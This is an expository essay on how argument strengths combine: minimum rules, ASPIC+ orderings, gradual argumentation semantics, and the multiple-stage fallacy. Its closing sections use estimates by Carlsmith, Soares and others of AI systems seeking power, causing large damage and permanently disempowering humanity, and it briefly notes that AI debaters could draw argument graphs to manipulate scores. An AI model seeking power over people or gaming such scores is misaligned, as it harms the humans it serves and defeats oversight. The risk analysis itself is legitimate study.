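Nicholas Rescher, another American philosopher, arrived at the minimum in a different way in the 1970s. His rules assign each claim a plausibility that reflects how reliable its sources are. The central rule, as Walton explains in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning* (1992), is that if a consistent set of claims entails a conclusion, the conclusion is at least as plausible as the least plausible claim in the set. It follows that "A and B" is exactly as plausible as the less plausible of A and B. It can't be more plausible than either claim, because it entails both, and it must be at least as plausible as the less plausible one, because the two together entail it.

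Walton tested this on two coin flips. "The first flip will be heads" and "the second flip will be heads" are consistent and independent, but "both flips will be heads" is clearly less plausible than either. Rescher also required the claims to fit with certain basic facts about the world, and this requirement might exclude such cases. But Rescher did not say which facts, so Walton found it hard to know where the rule applied.

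Walton kept the rule of taking the minimum strength among the premises for arguments that need all of them, because of how people argue. A critic who resists a conclusion looks for the premise that is easiest to attack, since the argument fails if that premise fails. The arguer can't expect to persuade the critic more strongly than that premise allows. Where premises support a conclusion separately, Walton took the maximum strength, as Pollock did, because the critic would have to defeat the strongest premise.

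He also described an expert system (a program that applies rules collected from specialists) that combined the minimum with multiplication. Under one of its rules, a stock is volatile if it is high-tech and in demand. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 that the stock is high-tech, 0.6 that it is in demand, and 0.6 in the rule itself. The program multiplies the lower of the two premises, 0.6, by the confidence in the rule, which gives 0.36. With this method, how the steps of an argument are arranged matters as much as how many there are. Ten premises at 0.9 that feed into a single rule at 0.9 give a confidence of 0.81 in the conclusion, while one certain premise followed by a chain of ten such rules gives 0.349.

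Possibility theory, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978, gives the minimum a clearer meaning. It ranks scenarios from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely unsurprising). A claim is as possible as the least surprising scenario in which it is true, and its certainty is 1 minus the possibility that it is false. Suppose each step of the ten-step argument has a certainty of 0.9, so the least surprising way for it to fail has a possibility of 0.1. The least surprising way for at least one of the ten steps to fail also has a possibility of 0.1, so the certainty that all ten hold is still 0.9.

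In this theory, only the least surprising failure counts, no matter how many other ways there are to fail. This suits people who can say which mishaps are far-fetched but not how often they happen. Someone who wants to know how often arguments like this one fail has to count all the mishaps, which the theory doesn't do.

### Weakest link or last link

Researchers who build computer models of argument often need to know only which of two conflicting arguments should win. One widely used model is ASPIC+, which Modgil and Prakken (2013) introduce in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*. Its arguments consist of premises, strict rules that guarantee their conclusions, and defeasible rules that create only a presumption. When two arguments conflict, a ranking of their premises and defeasible rules can decide which one wins.

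*A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) defines two ways to compare arguments. The stricter version of the weakest-link ordering ranks an argument below its rival if it has a defeasible rule weaker than every one in the rival and an uncertain premise weaker than every one in the rival. If neither argument has uncertain premises, only the rules count. The last-link ordering compares only the last defeasible rules used in each argument, or the premises if neither has any defeasible rules.

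The two orderings can disagree. Suppose a man was born in Scotland and loves fitness, and both facts are certain. Three defeasible rules apply:

| Rule | Rank |
|---|---|
| Scots like whisky | strongest |
| Fitness lovers do not like whisky | middle |
| People born in Scotland are Scottish | weakest |

The argument that he likes whisky uses his birthplace to conclude that he is Scottish, and then uses his being Scottish to conclude that he likes whisky. It loses under the weakest-link ordering because its birthplace rule is weaker than the fitness rule, but it wins under the last-link ordering because its last rule is the strongest of the three.

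Another case with the same structure involves a professor who snores in a library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, people who misbehave lose access, and professors are entitled to access. With the same ranking of rules, the professor loses access under the last-link ordering but keeps it under the weakest-link ordering. According to Chen et al. (2023), Modgil and Prakken think the weakest link suits questions of fact, such as the whisky case, while the last link suits questions about what people ought to do, such as the library case. This seems sensible for the whisky, since any doubt about whether the man is Scottish is also a reason to doubt that he likes it. For long factual arguments, the last-link ordering would be even more lenient than Pollock's rule, because it would ignore nine weak inferences if the tenth was strong.

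Under one version of these orderings, adding premises can even help an argument. This version ranks an argument below its rival only if every premise of the argument is weaker than some premise of the rival. An argument with a single weak premise then loses to a rival with a stronger one, but adding a strong premise, even an unnecessary one, prevents this. Under the stricter version, the argument still loses after the premise is added.

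Language models seem to apply the weakest-link ordering less accurately than the last-link ordering, although the minimum is easy to calculate. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,440 ASPIC+ problems. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 92.9 percent of the last-link problems and 71.8 percent of the weakest-link problems. The two groups contained different problems, so the ordering may not explain the whole gap. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the same problems under both orderings. It solved 16.7 percent of 60 weakest-link problems, and 26.7 percent after the researchers switched them to last link. On 60 other problems, switching from last link to weakest link lowered its score from 23.3 to 20 percent, a drop that could be chance.

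### Lotteries that cancel and lotteries that do not

Pollock's rule implies Justification Closure, so competent deduction always preserves justification. The lottery paradox shows the danger of this. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999 percent chance of losing. If that justifies believing of each ticket that it will lose, then deduction justifies believing that they will all lose, even though everyone knows that one will win.

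Pollock replied that these beliefs defeat one another. We have a strong reason to think that ticket 1 will lose. But if all the other tickets will lose, and one ticket must win, then ticket 1 will win. This opposing argument depends on beliefs just as well supported as the belief that ticket 1 will lose, so the two cancel out. The same reasoning applies to every ticket, so nobody is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose. The reply also handles the earlier argument about a ten-ticket lottery, whose steps can't all be true. Taking the minimum alone would give that argument a strength of 0.9, but it has no strength because its steps defeat one another.

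If the chances are unequal, the arguments only partly cancel. Suppose ticket 1 has one chance in a million and each of nine other tickets has about one chance in nine. The argument that ticket 1 will win assumes that each of the nine will lose, and that assumption has much weaker support than the belief that ticket 1 will lose. That belief therefore survives, somewhat weakened.

Lasonen-Aarnio objects that this solution may rule out too many beliefs. She first describes a way to turn it against any belief. She starts with a well-supported claim, such as that Paris is in France, and for each lottery ticket forms the statement "either Paris is not in France or this ticket will lose". Each statement is at least as probable as the ticket's losing. But the tickets can't all lose, so together the statements imply that Paris is not in France, and the belief about Paris now has an opposing argument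 like those in the lottery. Pollock answered that the statistical support for the parts does not carry over to artificial either-or statements of this kind, but Lasonen-Aarnio was not convinced.

Her main objection concerns the preface paradox, in which an author expects a mistake somewhere in a book of 1,000 claims. If at least one claim is false and 999 of them are true, the remaining one must be false. The author can argue this way against each claim in the book, and if these arguments worked as they do in the lottery, the author would not be justified in believing any of the claims.

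Pollock's solution depends on a difference between books and lotteries. Learning that 999,999 tickets have lost makes it certain that the last one will win, but learning that 999 claims in a book are true does not make the last one doubtful and may make it more credible. An author who uses those 999 claims to argue that the last one is false therefore undermines the reason for expecting a mistake. Such arguments fail, and the author remains justified in believing each claim.

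Lasonen-Aarnio replies with an example of 1,000 separate lotteries, each with 1,000 tickets and one winner. A person picks one ticket from each. The results are independent, so learning that 999 of the picked tickets have lost doesn't change the probability that the last one will lose. The collection is like the book in this respect, so Pollock has to say that the person is justified in believing of each picked ticket that it will lose. By deduction, the person is then justified in believing that none of them will win, even though the chance that at least one wins is 63 percent.

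Each picked ticket is also an ordinary ticket in its own lottery, and Pollock says nobody is justified in believing that such a ticket will lose. Whether the belief is justified seems to depend on how the ticket's owner thinks about it, though the odds are the same either way. Pollock had argued that if people were justified in believing their tickets would lose, they ought to refuse to buy one at any price, which he thought absurd. Lasonen-Aarnio points out that his own view has the same absurd result when the tickets come from separate lotteries.

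A defender could keep the weakest-link rule by giving up one of Pollock's other claims, but the 63 percent figure would be hard to avoid because it comes from joining many independent, well-supported beliefs, which the rule allows.

### Two steps or two hundred

If every step has a strength of 0.9, the weakest-link rule gives an argument a score of 0.9 whether it has two steps or 200. If the steps are independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.81 for the short argument and less than one in a billion for the long one. An arguer can also raise the score of a doubtful claim without new evidence by splitting it into smaller steps. A single step with a probability of 0.35 scores 0.35, but ten independent steps of 0.9 each, which together have about the same probability, score 0.9.

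Pollock would not have counted this as a mistake, because he did not offer the score as an estimate of how often such conclusions are true. He held that the correct degrees of justification are, by definition, the ones the mind's background process computes. That protects the rule from counterexamples based on frequency, but it makes the score less useful to anyone who has to act on the conclusion, such as a patient who wants to know how likely a diagnosis is to be wrong before deciding whether to have an operation.

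The minimum measures how well an argument stands up to one well-aimed challenge. If a critic can question only one step and knows which is weakest, the other steps hardly matter, whether there are nine or 199. Finding the minimum also identifies the step that most needs repair, unless several are equally weak. If all ten steps of an argument start at 0.9 and the arguer raises nine of them to 0.99, the probability that all ten hold rises from 0.35 to 0.82, but the weakest-link score stays at 0.9.

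## What gradual argumentation semantics do to a long chain

Multiplying probabilities and looking for the weakest link both require knowing first which claims form a chain. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI, instead draw a graph in which any claim can support or attack any other. They then apply a formula, called a gradual semantics, that gives every claim a strength, usually between 0 and 1. Design engineers have used such formulas to compare options after long debates, and more recently researchers have had language models draw the graphs. The ten-step argument with each step at 90 percent can score anywhere from about 0 to about 1, depending on the formula and how someone draws the argument.

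### Base scores and four formulas

Each claim starts with a base score, its strength before its supporters and attackers are counted. Users decide what this number means. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in the journal version of *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, suggest the certainty of a claim's premises or the trustworthiness of its source, among other things. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, suggests using the source's track record. If the count starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, an expert who has been right five times and wrong twice gets 6/9, or 0.67. Starting with ten of each gives 15/27, or 0.56. So neither a base score nor a strength calculated from it has to be a probability.

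The formula pools the strengths of a claim's supporters and attackers, then uses the result to move the base score up or down.

DF-QuAD (DF stands for "discontinuity-free") comes from engineering design. Baroni, Romano and colleagues (2015) presented its predecessor, QuAD, in *Automatic evaluation of design alternatives with quantitative argumentation*. QuAD computed one score from a claim's supporters and another from its attackers, and averaged them if the claim had both, so a weak objection could cause a sudden drop. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, give the example of letting diners control the ventilation of a dining room. The points in favour gave this option a strength of 0.95. A single objection with a strength of 0.2 cuts that to 0.675 under QuAD, but only to 0.85 under DF-QuAD.

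DF-QuAD pools supporters with strengths v1, v2, …, vk like this, and pools attackers in the same way:

pooled strength = 1 − (1 − v1)(1 − v2)…(1 − vk)

This is also the probability that at least one of several independent reasons is sound. Let b be the base score, s the pooled support and a the pooled attack. The adjustment, which Rago, Čyras and Toni restate in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, is then

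strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is greater than a,

strength = b − b(a − s) otherwise.

For the ventilation, b is 0.5, s is 0.9 and a is 0.2, so the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

Potyka's quadratic energy model treats the graph as a physical system. Supporters pull a claim's strength towards 1, attackers pull it towards 0, and its base score pulls it back to where it started. The strengths begin at the base scores and change continuously until the forces balance. Let E, the "energy", be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths, and let h(x) = x²/(1 + x²). At balance,

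strength = b + (1 − b) × h(E) if E is positive,

strength = b − b × h(−E) if E is negative,

and the strength equals the base score if E is zero.

The Euler-based semantics, from Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2017), in *Evaluation of Arguments in Weighted Bipolar Graphs*, uses the same E in an exponent:

strength = 1 − (1 − b²)/(1 + b × e^E).

It applies only to graphs without loops and to base scores below 1. However many attackers a claim has, its strength never falls below the square of its base score, so a claim that starts at 0.9 can't drop below 0.81.

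The weighted h-categorizer is simpler because it deals only with attacks. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, define it as

strength = b/(1 + sum of the attackers' strengths).

The formulas give widely different results even on small graphs. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.1 has one supporter with a strength of 0.99. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.991, the quadratic energy model gives it 0.55, and the Euler-based semantics gives it 0.22. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call DF-QuAD's result a "big jump" and object that the claim ends up stronger than its only supporter.

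### Three ways to draw the ten-step argument

The most natural way to draw the chain is as a row of ten claims, each with a base score of 0.9 and each supporting the next. In this "supporting chain", DF-QuAD gives the second claim a score of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, the third 0.999, and so on. Each link removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, so the tenth claim scores 0.9999999999. The remaining doubt, one in ten billion, is the same as in the earlier example of convergent support.

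Whether this is a mistake depends on where the 0.9 came from. If someone judged each claim 90 percent likely assuming the earlier ones, the figure already includes their support, and DF-QuAD counts that support twice. If each claim is 90 percent likely by itself, the last claim doesn't depend on the other nine, so the argument isn't really a chain.

A more careful user might give the first claim a base score of 0.9 and the rest a base score of 0, since nobody would believe them without the argument. In this bare chain, the second claim gets 0 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and so does every later claim, however long the chain is. This matches the weakest-link rule only because all the steps are equally doubtful. If the seventh step had a probability of 0.6, the weakest-link rule would give the chain 0.6, but the graph would still give 0.9 because it has no place for doubts about any step after the first.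 A formula that also accepts weights on the links could fix this. If each of the nine links in a ten-claim chain had a weight of 0.9, and the formula multiplied the strength passing through each link by its weight, the conclusion would score 0.349.

The remaining way to draw the chain is as a list of doubts. The conclusion has a base score of 1, and ten claims attack it ("step 1 is wrong", "step 2 is wrong" and so on), each with a base score of 0.1. DF-QuAD combines these attacks into a strength of 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.651, which leaves the conclusion at 0.349, the same value the product rule gives for independent steps.

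| Drawing | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based | h-categorizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting chain (every claim starts at 0.9) | 0.9999999999 | 0.947 | 0.943 | does not apply |
| Bare chain (later claims start at 0) | 0.9 | almost 0 | 0 | does not apply |
| List of doubts (conclusion starts at 1) | 0.349 | 0.5 | does not apply | 0.5 |

In the quadratic energy model, strength falls very quickly along the bare chain. Successive claims get 0.9, 0.448, 0.167 and 0.027, and every claim from the fifth on gets less than 0.001. Even if the first claim is completely certain, the second gets only 0.5, the third 0.2 and the fourth 0.04, so a proof with flawless inferences from a known fact would look worthless after a few lines. The Euler-based semantics keeps any claim that starts at 0 at 0, whatever supports it. On the list of doubts, it lowers the conclusion too little. It does not allow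 a base score of 1, and if the conclusion starts at 0.99 instead, ten doubts of 0.1 lower it only to 0.985.

The two scores of 0.5 in the bottom row match only because the ten doubts add up to exactly 1. The h-categorizer gives 1/(1 + 1), and the quadratic energy model gives 1 − 1/(1 + 1). For a total doubt of D, the two formulas become 1/(1 + D) and 1/(1 + D²), so the scores differ when the argument gets longer or shorter.

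| Steps at 90 percent each, as a list of doubts | DF-QuAD | h-categorizer | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.833 | 0.962 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

The quadratic energy model gives a score of 0.99 to a single step with a 90 percent chance of being right. That score can't be the step's probability, so it is reasonable only if strength means something else, such as how far an objection should move an undecided audience.

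DF-QuAD's agreement with the product rule is also fragile. Suppose someone adds a separate reason for the conclusion with a strength of 0.7. Pooled support now exceeds the pooled attack of 0.651, so the conclusion returns to its starting score of 1 and the ten doubts have no effect. If the new reason is independent and has a 70 percent chance of establishing the conclusion, the probability that either it or the chain succeeds is only 0.80.

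Amgoud and colleagues offer two alternatives to the h-categorizer, which differ on whether many weak attackers should count for more than one strong one. The first uses only the strongest attacker, which they think suits disputes between experts: if a Fields medallist asserts something and three students deny it, most people will believe the medallist. Under this formula, ten doubts of 0.1 leave the conclusion at 1/1.1, or 0.909, and so would a thousand. The second depends mostly on the number of attackers, which they think suits a contest over who is the best YouTuber. With the same ten doubts, it leaves the conclusion at 1/11.1, or 0.09. This second formula works badly for a chain of reasoning, because even one negligible doubt would halve the conclusion's strength.

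The way an argument is drawn as a graph can therefore affect whether length helps it. Under DF-QuAD, having ten steps helps an argument if they are drawn as a supporting chain, hurts it if they are drawn as a list of doubts, and makes no difference if they are drawn as a bare chain. This matters most when whoever draws the graph also wants to win, as in AI debate. Rago and colleagues point out that users of DF-QuAD can work backwards from a desired score, for example by adding supporters or changing base scores. They present this as useful for designers but warn that it is undesirable where manipulation could be a problem.

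### Why supporters strengthen a claim

The designers had good reasons for letting supporters add up. In one of Baroni and colleagues' case studies, a civil engineer compared pad, raft and pile foundations for a multistorey building on former industrial land, listing points for and against each. Such points are mostly convergent. If piles cost more than the engineer hoped, their ability to carry the load still counts in their favour. Baroni and colleagues also wanted additional support to matter less when a claim is already strong, as they thought it does in human debate, and the pooling rule does this.

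Support in QuAD is explicitly different from logical support. In logic-based argument graphs, only another attack can counter an attack. In QuAD, a good point in favour can compensate for a point against, as it does when people choose between buildings. Nobody designed these formulas to check proofs, and when they fail at it, the mistake is in drawing the steps of a proof as a list of points in its favour.

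Amgoud and Ben-Naim come closer to addressing chains. They describe a single argument as a chain of premises, a link and a conclusion. An attack on one part can destroy the whole argument, but support for one part does not necessarily make the whole strong. In their example, someone argues that restaurant Y must serve good food because restaurant X does and both are Italian. Learning that the two use the same products helps the argument, but it remains weak because they may have different chefs. Amgoud and Ben-Naim conclude that a supporter should never count for more than an equally strong attacker.

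They also limited each supporter to closing at most half of the gap between a claim's strength and 1. The 2018 version of their formula replaces e with 2 to keep within this limit, because with e one supporter could close up to 63 percent of the gap. The limit lowers the scores in the supporting chain, but the last claim still scores 0.93, higher than any of the claims would score alone. Amgoud and Ben-Naim apply their insight about chains only to the parts of a single argument, which the graph does not show, and they require that support from one argument never weaken another.

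That requirement is sensible for support that a claim could do without. But each new step in a chain is one more thing that has to be true, and entering it as a supporter makes the formula treat it as optional.

Newer work keeps the requirement. In *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, Wang and Shen (2026) give each claim two scores, one for acceptability and one for rejectability, so that their formulas settle on definite strengths even in graphs with loops. They list as a desirable property that each added supporter with nonzero strength raises a claim's acceptability, but one of their three formulas gives up this property and considers only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker. Under that formula, the list of doubts leaves the conclusion with an acceptability of 1 and a rejectability of 0.09, whether it has ten steps or a thousand.

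Potyka also mentions that influence in these graphs, unlike in probability, runs only along the arrows, from a supporter or attacker to its target. Suppose the ten steps are independent and together guarantee the conclusion, and someone then proves the conclusion false. At least one step must be wrong, so the probability of each falls from 0.9 to about 0.85. In the graph, all ten stay at 0.9 because no arrow leads back to them.

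### Joint support

The obvious remedy is to let users mark claims that support another claim only in combination. *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Bipolar SETAFs* (Yun and Vesic, 2021) adapts three existing gradual semantics to graphs in which a set of claims can jointly attack or support another claim. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back* (2021) repeats one of their examples, which no graph with only one-to-one arrows can express. Heat is a reason against jogging (weight 0.8), and so is rain (0.5), but heat and rain together are a reason for it (0.2), presumably because the rain cools the runner.

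Yun and Vesic give a set the force of its weakest member. If the ten steps form one set that supports a conclusion with a base score of 0, the set has a force of 0.9 and DF-QuAD gives the conclusion a score of 0.9. Joint support stops the steps from adding up, but it also brings back the weakest-link rule's problem with long arguments, because the number of steps doesn't affect the result.

A set of jointly supporting claims doesn't have to take the force of its weakest member. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back* explains that this rule amounts to joining the claims with "and" in one kind of fuzzy logic, a family of logics in which statements can be partly true. Another fuzzy logic multiplies the values, which would give the set a force of 0.349. A third subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, with a minimum of 0, which would give a force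 of 0. A user who marks the steps as joint support still has to choose among these three rules, the same ones that probabilists and their critics argue about, and the graph doesn't show which to use.

Joint support also exists in systems without numbers, which only sort claims into accepted and rejected. *Technical Report of "Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal"* (2020) defines a deductive version, in which anyone who accepts all the supporting claims must accept the supported one. It converts joint supports into joint attacks so that standard methods can handle them. This version restores the backward influence that the scored graphs lack, since anyone who rejects the conclusion can't accept all ten steps. But because it has no degrees of acceptance, it can't distinguish ten steps at 90 percent from ten at 99.9 percent.

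Two recent papers extend this work. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) scores the assumptions behind arguments, using graphs in which several assumptions can jointly attack or support. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) returns to accepting or rejecting arguments instead of scoring them. It relaxes the common rule that a reasonable person must accept every argument they can defend against all attacks, so a person may reject such an argument simply because they doubt it. This describes the reader of a long chain better than most of the scored systems do.

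### Language models that build the graphs

Until recently, people had to write the claims, draw the arrows and choose the base scores. Baroni and colleagues admitted that choosing base scores was "far from simple" and had no method for it. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for all three tasks. The model writes arguments for and against a given claim and estimates how strong each one is. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's strength, and the system labels the claim true if that strength is at least 0.5.

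Freedman and colleagues varied the depth of the graph and the claim's base score. At depth 1, the graph contains only arguments about the claim itself, and at depth 2 it also contains arguments about those arguments. The claim's base score was either a neutral 0.5 or the model's estimate. The table shows the accuracy in four of their comparisons, alongside the best result from simpler methods that use no graph.

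| Model | Best without a graph | Neutral base score, depth 1 | Neutral base score, depth 2 | Estimated base score, depth 1 | Estimated base score, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B, other claims | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B, other claims | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

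The source of the base score affected accuracy more than the depth of the graph did. Having the model estimate the base score usually raised accuracy by several points, which suggests that much of the useful information was in the model's initial estimate of the claim. Adding a second layer of arguments never raised accuracy by more than two points and sometimes lowered it by up to three. In all four comparisons, the best method without a graph did better than any graph. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and stronger ones may write better arguments or judge them more accurately.

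Freedman and colleagues also value the graphs because a user can see why the system reached its verdict and challenge it, either by changing a base score or by disputing whether one argument supports another. They prove that DF-QuAD responds properly to both kinds of challenge. This is of limited help to a critic of a long chain, who may accept every base score and every link between arguments and object only to the way the formula combines them.

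*MArgE* (2025), which merges argument trees from several language models, describes the same cutoff of 0.5 for calling a claim true. With such a cutoff, the choice of formula can reverse the verdict on a long argument. When the ten-step argument is written as a list of doubts, its conclusion scores 0.349 under DF-QuAD and would be called false. Under the h-categorizer or the quadratic energy model, it scores exactly 0.5, which is just enough to be called true. If a language model drew the steps as a supporting chain instead, the conclusion would score close to 1 under DF-QuAD and would also be called true.

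## When multiplying makes a conclusion look too improbable

The product rule is only as accurate as the probabilities that go into it, and for most arguments those are someone's judgments. If a cautious reader rates every step a little too low, the small errors compound. A reader who never goes above 90 percent for any step will give a ten-step argument a probability of at most 0.349, even if every step deserves 99 percent and the product should be 0.904. Some critics think this happens so often that people should stop estimating probabilities this way.

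### Donald Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages, from an early free-for-all among the candidates to the party convention, and gave Trump about a 50 percent chance of getting through each. Multiplying these chances gives 1/64, or 1.6 percent, which Silver rounded to 2. Morris (2016) recalled in *Fortune* that Silver's team compared Trump to flimsy earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann.

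Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used the case in a 2016 Facebook post to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, assigns each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. When Yudkowsky wrote the post, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that Trump would pass the other two, but bettors on prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

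Yudkowsky has three criticisms of this style of reasoning. One is that people multiply unconditional probabilities, when they should estimate the chance of passing a late stage by assuming the candidate has passed all the earlier ones. A Trump who had already won several primaries was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

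He also claims that people avoid probabilities near 1. The markets' 74 percent implied something like a 90 percent chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80 percent chance that he would then win the convention. Without a market to support them, such estimates seem reckless, especially to readers who have learned that events people call 90 percent likely tend to happen less often than that. If people won't give any stage more than a middling probability, a sceptic can make any outcome look improbable by listing more stages.

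The remaining criticism is that people ignore other routes to the conclusion, so they multiply in the probability of a stage that the outcome didn't require. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case, although Trump did win enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, which was Silver's sixth obstacle.

The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. Market prices in March reflected his margins, the polls and his rivals dropping out, as well as the four stages he had passed, so the gap between 25 and 74 percent is not due only to Silver's failure to condition on the earlier stages. A single nomination also cannot prove that 2 percent was wrong, but Silver later wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low and that 10 or 15 percent would have been appropriate (quoted in the forum post *We didn't just get unlucky*, 2016). A modest change to each stage's probability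 is enough to reach that range, since six stages at 70 percent give 11.8 percent.

Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who also analyses polls, agreed with Silver's admission that he had not built a real statistical model, and added that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time (Wang, 2016, *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*). If Wang is right, Silver's main mistake was guessing the 50 percent figures, and he might have guessed just as badly in a single stage.

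### A true rule and poor numbers

The chain rule is a theorem, and Yudkowsky's three objections are to how people use it. He still advises against the method entirely and says he has never used it.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied probabilities to get a low estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky called this an egregious example. Kaufman replied that all his estimates were conditional on the earlier stages, that he had left out other routes because one seemed far more likely than the rest, and that he would love cryonics to work. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

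A commenter on the post explained why conditioning is harder than Kaufman's reply suggests. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3 percent chance that getting a person frozen and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, that would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would be more likely to develop revival technology, so most of the later estimates ought to rise. Kaufman had about 30 estimates to check for connections like this. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, split questions into stages all the time. This is only one person's memory, but it is some evidence against a general ban on splitting questions this way.

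People can also make the opposite error, listing many alternative routes to an outcome to make it look likely. If an outcome could come about in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 2 percent, the chance that at least one happens is 18 percent. If a reader is reluctant to use very low probabilities and gives each route 10 percent, the total becomes 65 percent. The same thing can happen without figures, when someone says that a plan could fail in many ways and leaves the listener to imagine the total.

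Both errors appear in a recent dispute between Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity at 2.6 percent. He named five things that might prevent it:

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the things above it have not |
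|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe | 70% |
| Better safety methods make it safe | 70% |
| People see a near miss and shut it down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.026. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had explicitly conditioned on the earlier failures. He added that people often make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, by rating a combination of events as too likely.

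Harms answered that saying "this is conditional" does not make it so. The third row, for example, applies only if ordinary training has failed, which would be a sign that making AI safe is harder than the blogger expects. Yet he gives better methods the same 70 percent he gave ordinary training. If the figure for better methods were 40 percent, the final estimate would double to 5.2 percent.

Harms objected most to the blogger's habit of falling back on general uncertainty at each step. He parodied it by asking, for each of the next hundred years, whether humanity will survive superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in that year. Answering 99 percent each time sounds modest, but multiplying the answers gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within the century. Vague doubt about each step makes catastrophe look likely here because the chain leads to survival rather than catastrophe.

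### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a much more careful estimate of the risk from AI in April 2021. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises about what will happen by 2070.

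| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate, given the premises above |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
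| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

The product of the six figures is 5.1 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he did not revise the figures.

He had anticipated all three of Yudkowsky's objections. He warned that it is hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, that people's reluctance to give very high probabilities makes the conclusions of longer arguments look less probable, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. He therefore treated 5 percent as a lower limit and would have added a percentage point or two for other ways the conclusion could be true. His estimates ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent when he tried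 pessimistic and optimistic figures. But he also pointed out that a short argument can hide uncertain steps, and that some conclusions do require many things to be true.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This agreement is not strong evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he had tried to make his estimates consistent across the versions.

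Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thought the method had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards a product of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these, and Soares worried that it reflected this drift more than anything about AI.

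Soares assigned the three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. When he tried the six premises, he got 69 percent, and he took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy himself. The drop also roughly measures how much the format matters, at least for someone on guard against it, and eight points is small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 77. The format may have affected Carlsmith more, but his six estimates have a geometric mean of 61 percent, compared with 94 percent for Soares's. Most of that difference probably comes from their beliefs about AI, and Soares agreed that they disagreed substantially on the subject.

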